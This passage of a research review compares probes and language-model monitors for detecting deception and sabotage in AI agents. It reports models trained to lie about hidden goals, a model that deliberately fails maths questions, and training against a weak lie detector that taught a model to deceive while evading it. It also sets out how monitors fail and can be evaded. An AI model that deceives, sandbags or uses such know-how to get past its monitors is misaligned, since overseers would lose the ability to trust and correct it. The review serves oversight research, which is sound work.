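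| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Language model reading the reasoning | – | 0.82 | – | – |

Both probes kept some ability to rank lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary replies no longer separated the two well. The last detector's 0.82 is inflated, because Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. They point out that any such test is circular, because researchers must detect a model's belief to prove that it is lying, so the test leaves out lies that nobody can detect.

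More capable models were easier to monitor when they were prompted to lie. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the rank correlation between a model's capability and the detector's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector. Nobody has shown the same trend for models trained to lie.

### Catching sabotage with larger probes

A single direction at one layer may be too simple to capture every kind of lie, and a few hundred sentences may be too few to train a probe. To address both problems, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half containing a falsehood. In most cases the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the transcript, so the label doesn't depend on guessing what a particular model believes. They trained four kinds of probe, from averaged linear ones to a small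 transformer that combines activations from many tokens and six layers.

To score a response, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and run the probe once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The score is the difference between the two outputs, which cancels anything about the conversation that affects both equally.

In the main test, agents worked on computer tasks, and some agents were also instructed to carry out a hidden task, such as sabotage. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The gap was larger at a 1% false-alarm rate, where one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the agent Qwen3.5-397B's sabotage steps than Kimi K3, a large language model used as a monitor.

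This result is harder to attribute to the probe detecting the prompt. Steps an agent took before it began its hidden task counted as honest, although the instructions were already in the prompt. A probe that detected only the instructions would have raised false alarms on those steps. But Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds using honest steps from the test itself, which a real operator couldn't do in advance, and they acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in practice. Some commercial models might have been stronger baselines, but they refused too many of the monitoring requests.

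*AgentDecept* (2026) shows how much the threshold can matter. Its probe for falsified claims by agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate and only 18.9% at 1%. The agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed their transcripts. The probe must therefore have been detecting something in the text that GLM's activations reflect, not Gemini's intentions.

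Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes kept improving with more data, with no sign of levelling off at 153,000 transcripts. Hopkins and colleagues had found the opposite when they fine-tuned whole models as lie detectors. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on others, and training on more kinds of lie didn't help. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Hopkins and colleagues used only about 5,000 examples per training set and tested on different lies.

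Probes also take little compute to run, because they reuse activations that the model has already computed and don't need a second language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats this as central to proposals for using probes against misuse by users, which is a different target from deception by the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that the leading methods for monitoring agents read text, and they urge developers to add probes.

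### Lies that the text cannot reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on seven of the hidden-goal models from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. They trained a separate probe for each model and measured how well it distinguished the model's false denials of its own goal from its honest denials of goals it didn't have. AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, about 0.82 on the two with secrets about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that deliberately fails maths questions. The last figure rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the bad behaviour, so the model may have lacked information about its habit until then.

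In one comparison, two models gave the same denial of having a particular goal, but only one was lying. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. Topic and wording can't explain this result, but the models were trained differently, so the probe may have detected some other difference between them.

The probes did no better overall than a much simpler method, which measures how likely the model is to admit the lie when asked. Its median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the transformer probe. The test included only lies that a monitor could confirm from the model's written reasoning.

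The eighth model steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company and denies doing so. With customers on a free plan, it behaves like the original model. The probe caught 94% of the model's lies to business customers about having this goal, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free customers doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, the probe is working correctly, but an auditor who questioned the model as a free customer would find almost nothing.

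## How much of the image record carries over to language-model monitors?

The image record is a good guide to how language-model monitors will perform against someone who plants a backdoor, and a fair guide to how they will perform against users who can keep trying. It is less useful for predicting how they will perform against a model that deceives without ever having trained against its monitor. Most image tests had one kind of attacker, who changed pixels and could usually compute the network's gradients. Language-model monitors have several possible adversaries, who differ in what they can change and find out.

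### Who is the adversary?

| Adversary | What it can change | What it can learn about the monitor | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image attacker in most tests | Pixel values | Scores and gradients | A perturbation budget such as 8/255 |
| User of a language model | The whole prompt | Often only whether the system blocks a request | Time, money and the risk of a ban |
| Someone who trains or supplies the model | Weights or training data | Gradients of any monitor they build themselves | The model must still seem to work normally |
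| The model itself | Its own outputs | Nothing directly, unless its training depends on the monitor | It must still carry out its plan |

A user resembles the image attacker but has much less information, because a commercial system doesn't return the monitor's score or gradient. Refusals still give the user some information, though. The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier* describes an automated attack that succeeded with only yes-or-no feedback against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content.

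Tests of monitors against users often give the attacker even less feedback than that. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that reads the activations of Beam, a Reflection AI model, and flags help with cyberattacks. The team replayed successful attacks that a red-teaming agent had made on Beam without the probe, which makes this a zero-knowledge attack in the terms of the image literature. With the probe, the share of attempts that succeeded and went unflagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. For 16 of the 88 harmful goals, however, at least one successful attack still got through, and an attacker may need only one.

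Google DeepMind's cyber-misuse probe for Gemini missed 8.6% of plain attack prompts and 42.5% of prompts that a language model had rewritten in a single attempt, without feedback from the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* acknowledges that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Someone who trains the model is in the same position as the attackers who hid image backdoors. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* treats this case as a game in which the attacker may modify the model in any way, as long as the strategy works for a randomly chosen trigger. It proves that the defender can recognise triggered inputs efficiently if the model belongs to a class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. Nobody has shown that large neural networks belong to such a class.

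The third adversary, the model itself, has no counterpart in the image tests. The model can't compute a monitor's gradient while it answers a question, but training can teach it to evade the monitor. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) used lie detectors in training. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the model became mostly honest and lied in 8% of its responses. With one that caught 57%, the model learned to deceive, and almost all its responses scored below the detector's threshold. Many of them still scored well above honest responses, so a stricter threshold might have caught some.

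### Text has no ε

In image attacks, a perturbation budget keeps the correct label fixed, because a picture of a dog still shows a dog after each pixel changes by at most 8/255 of its range. Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) argue in *Position* that language models have no equivalent limit, since a harmful answer is harmful whatever prompt produced it. Carlini and Tramèr also broke many of the image detectors.

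*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) adds that people don't check prompts, so an attacker gains little by making changes invisible. It proposes limiting the attacker's computation, measured in runs of the model, rather than the visibility of the changes. By that standard, a defence is useful if it makes attacks take much more computation, even if they eventually succeed. This standard mattered little in the image literature, because a thousand gradient steps took almost no computation. A language-model user who needs a thousand attempts may lose their account before one succeeds.

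The theorem that robust detection implies robust classification also stops applying here, partly because of how distance is measured. Counting changed words would satisfy the triangle inequality that Tramèr's proof needs, but adding "not" to "the payment has gone through" changes whether the sentence is true. Two texts one word apart can therefore need different labels, and then no system can be robust to one-word changes in either of them.

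The larger difficulty is that a monitor gives everything it accepts the same label, "honest". Tramèr's construction classifies a rejected input by finding a nearby input that the system accepts and copying its label. Applied to a monitor, it produces a classifier that labels every response "honest". That classifier is useless, so its existence doesn't limit how good a monitor can be. The check that cast doubt on 12 of 14 image detectors therefore can't be used to challenge a monitor's claimed results.

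### What is normal for a general assistant?

A CIFAR-10 detector has to recognise ten kinds of object as normal, but a monitor for a general assistant has to handle requests on any subject, in many languages, and sometimes with a whole software project attached. No set of trusted examples covers all of that, so the monitor will constantly receive harmless inputs unlike the examples it was built on.

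In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) measured how a mismatch between training and test data affects linear probes when no one is trying to cause false alarms. They set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of lies. A probe trained on the same kind of data as the test flagged 0.3% of honest responses on a Llama model and 1.9% on a Qwen model. Probes trained on two other collections of lies flagged 3.7% and 14% of honest responses on Llama, and 43% and 67% on Qwen.

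Length alone can have the same effect. One probe design in the Gemini tests flagged 1.1% of short, ordinary prompts and 82% of very long ones. Other designs largely avoided the problem, including the one chosen for further tests, which flagged 0.7% of the short prompts and 1.2% of the long ones. But the engineers had to know about the problem to choose those designs.

*TMT* (2026) describes a backdoor detector for models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. Earlier detectors, fitted to harmless runs of three tasks, also had trouble telling a new harmless task from triggered behaviour. TMT did better on the new tasks, catching 100%, 83% and 74% of triggered runs in three attacks while rejecting 0.6%, 8.6% and 0% of harmless ones.

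False alarms can also become rarer when the traffic changes. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions. It then flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, but 5.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions. Because a monitor's false-alarm rate depends on the traffic, operators need to measure it on their own traffic.

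### A base-rate example

Suppose that a model writes a million responses and 100 of them are deceptive. A monitor catches 95% of the deceptive ones and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It raises 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about 0.9% of its alarms are real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = πc / ( πc + (1 − π)a )

where π is the share of responses that are deceptive, c is the share of those that the monitor catches, and a is the false-alarm rate.

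If the monitor catches only 20% of deceptive runs, about 0.2% of its alarms are real. A catch rate this low is realistic, since the falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught 18.9% of deceptive runs at its 1% setting. The total number of alarms falls only from 10,094 to 10,019, so an operator who watched only that total would not notice that the monitor had stopped catching most of the deception.

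A monitor with a 95% catch rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%, or one honest response in 10,500, for half its alarms to be real. Long tasks make this harder because each turn can raise a false alarm. The 1% false-alarm rate in *AgentDecept* applies to single turns, and runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, about 15% of honest runs would contain at least one.

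Nobody knows the true share of deceptive responses. *AI safety at the frontier* summarises research that found scheming rates close to 0% in realistic settings, though a small change to the prompt or the tools could raise them dramatically. *AgentDecept* put agents under pressure, and an automated judge found deception in between none of Claude Opus 5's runs and 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. At a 24.8% rate, 97% of alarms from the monitor that catches 95% of deception at a 1% false-alarm rate would be correct. A benchmark with a high rate of deception can therefore make a monitor look far more precise than it would be in ordinary use.

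A second monitor can help a lot if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it checks only the flagged responses, with the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's. About 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so 47% of alarms are real. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, that share stays at 0.9%.

Even the weaker monitor could be useful for an audit. A reviewer who read 500 randomly chosen alarms from it would expect to find one real case, compared with about five for the stronger monitor. One confirmed case might be enough to withdraw a model. Automatically blocking every flagged response would be harder to justify, because it would block about 10,000 honest ones.

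### The case against the analogy

The attack that did the most damage to the image detectors has no direct counterpart in language models. Tramèr and colleagues fooled the classifier and the detector together by copying the features of a real picture from another class. But a deceptive response has to differ from an honest one, and if a model's activations at some layer matched those behind an honest response at every token, the later layers would produce the honest response. The activations must therefore differ in some way that a monitor could find.

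This argument doesn't guarantee that a given monitor will find the difference. A linear probe reads one direction at one layer, and the activations may differ in another direction or at another layer. With image backdoors, a classifier trained with labels can easily detect a difference that detectors trained without labels miss. The argument also doesn't cover a false "I do not know", which uses the same words as an honest one. The final activations may be the same in both cases, so the monitor would have to read the layers where the model recalls the answer.

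Image attackers could also take many gradient steps against a fixed detector. A model that begins to deceive after its release gets no gradient, no detector score and no second attempt, so the oblivious image tests, in which detectors often did well, look like the better precedent. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* found adversarial images relatively easy to detect with off-the-shelf techniques, but did not test its detectors against an adaptive attack. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that its activation detectors caught adversarial images in ordinary vision networks but not in robust ones.

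The oblivious case isn't always easy for monitors either. Cooney and colleagues trained models to lie without training them against a probe, yet detection was much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie.

Operators can also keep a monitor secret or change it. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attackers succeeded because they could train a substitute on similar data, which is much harder when the original is a closed commercial model. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten confirmed bad cases and many harmless ones, and larger models needed fewer bad cases. An operator who confirms a few misses could therefore change the monitor quickly by fitting a new probe to them.

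But a new probe on the same activations may have the same blind spots. Borji's attack on the Mahalanobis detector also got past a second detector fitted on different images, although the attacker had full access to the network. Rando and colleagues add that secrecy keeps outsiders from testing a system properly, so its owner may not learn of its weaknesses either.

Text is harder to search than pixels because an attacker can't change a word by 1/255, as they can a pixel value. Rando and colleagues report that gradient methods work less well on text and that people are still better than automated searches at finding worst-case inputs. This hinders attackers, but it also weakens the evidence that a monitor is robust, since an attack may fail only because the search was poor. That happened with several image detectors, even though their designers could use gradients.

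Defenders also have the advantage of access to the weights. An operator can compare a model with an earlier version, rerun a suspicious prompt or question the model about its answer. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, argues that methods using a model's internal representations are more promising than monitors without that access, which it says have structural limits. Image defenders had the weights too, but in most adaptive tests so did the attackers. The advantage is therefore largest against users of a closed model and smaller against an attacker who trained the model.

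Evading detection may also make an adversary's attack less effective. Changing an image by 1/255 had no drawback that mattered to the attacker, but Haselhorst and colleagues' Harry Potter backdoor became much less reliable after they trained it to evade detection. They tested only one backdoor this way.

Finally, a monitor can be useful even if some attacks beat it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) calls its classifiers practical and efficient safeguards while conceding that no defence is perfectly robust. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little progress in the worst case. Whether average or worst-case robustness matters more depends on the harm, since a company can tolerate an occasional successful scam but perhaps not a single successful bioweapon recipe.

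### Six predictions

Keeping the monitor secret helps mainly against users, as does the difficulty of searching over text. The lack of a search for ways to evade the monitor helps mainly against the model itself. None of these helps much against someone who trained the model. The predictions below allow for this, and their percentages are judgements rather than calculations.

| Prediction | Confidence | Result that would refute it |
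|---|---|---|
| Catch rates from oblivious tests fall sharply when users with feedback, or trainers, adapt to the monitor | 90% | Skilled outside teams with full access cut the catch rate by less than 10 percentage points on most of the monitors they try |
| Monitors catch less deception the more it resembles honest work | 85% for anomaly detectors, 65% for probes | Catch rates stay level as matched honest and deceptive responses become harder to tell apart |
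| A threshold set on one kind of traffic gives a false-alarm rate at least three times too high or too low on another | 95% | The rate stays within that range across new languages, tools and prompt lengths |
| A second score from the same activations adds less than a monitor that uses different evidence | 80% | Both additions catch equally more deception at the same total false-alarm rate |
| Training against a monitor that misses much of the deception produces models that deceive and pass | 75% | Models become honest in several new tasks with a monitor that catches about 60% of lies |
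| The best monitor on one model is often not the best on another | 75% | Rankings of ten or more monitors agree closely across five families of models |

The first prediction is based on the twenty image detectors that attackers evaded in four re-evaluations. A fair confidence is closer to 60% for a model that has never trained against its monitor, because the image record has no close precedent for that case. Alfano and colleagues treat models that deliberately try to evade monitoring as an open question.

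Deception that resembles honest work is like a near-OOD image, which shares most of its features with the training data. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* found that the distance between the centres of the normal and anomalous groups explained detection performance well. Close resemblance should shrink that distance and make deception harder to detect. This prediction is less certain for probes, because they can learn from labelled examples which small differences matter. For example, the best probe in *Telling FIBS* separated identical denials by two models almost perfectly.

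*AgentDecept* gives some direct support to the prediction about combined scores. It trained separate probes for false claims, concealment and evasive wording, all on the same layer. At the 2% setting, the probe for false claims caught 21 of 37 deceptive runs. An alarm that sounded when any of the three probes fired caught 14 of 39 runs from a slightly broader set at the same nominal setting. Each extra probe adds false alarms, so the combined alarm needs stricter thresholds.

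Combining monitors that use different kinds of evidence has worked better. The Gemini engineers passed the 8% of cases on which their probe was least certain to a language model, and the two together made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The detector from Keenan and colleagues would also be a good one to combine with a probe, because it doesn't use activations and still worked on backdoors trained to hide from detectors that do.

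For training against a monitor, the main evidence is the contrast between the detectors that caught 95% and 57% of lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues scaled up the same method and found that even a detector set to catch 99% of lies in the training data missed some deception. The deceptive responses it missed made up 34% of the total for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. Two reasons to keep the confidence at 75% are that the results improved with model size and that the test was artificial, since the conversation always contained enough information to identify the lie.

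The last prediction comes from Krumpl and colleagues' 56 image networks. The networks all had the same design, yet a detector's rank on one was a poor guide to its rank on another. Language models differ from one another more than those networks did. EleutherAI fine-tuned Mistral and Llama in the same way, but its detectors worked on most tasks with Mistral and failed on most non-arithmetic tasks with Llama.
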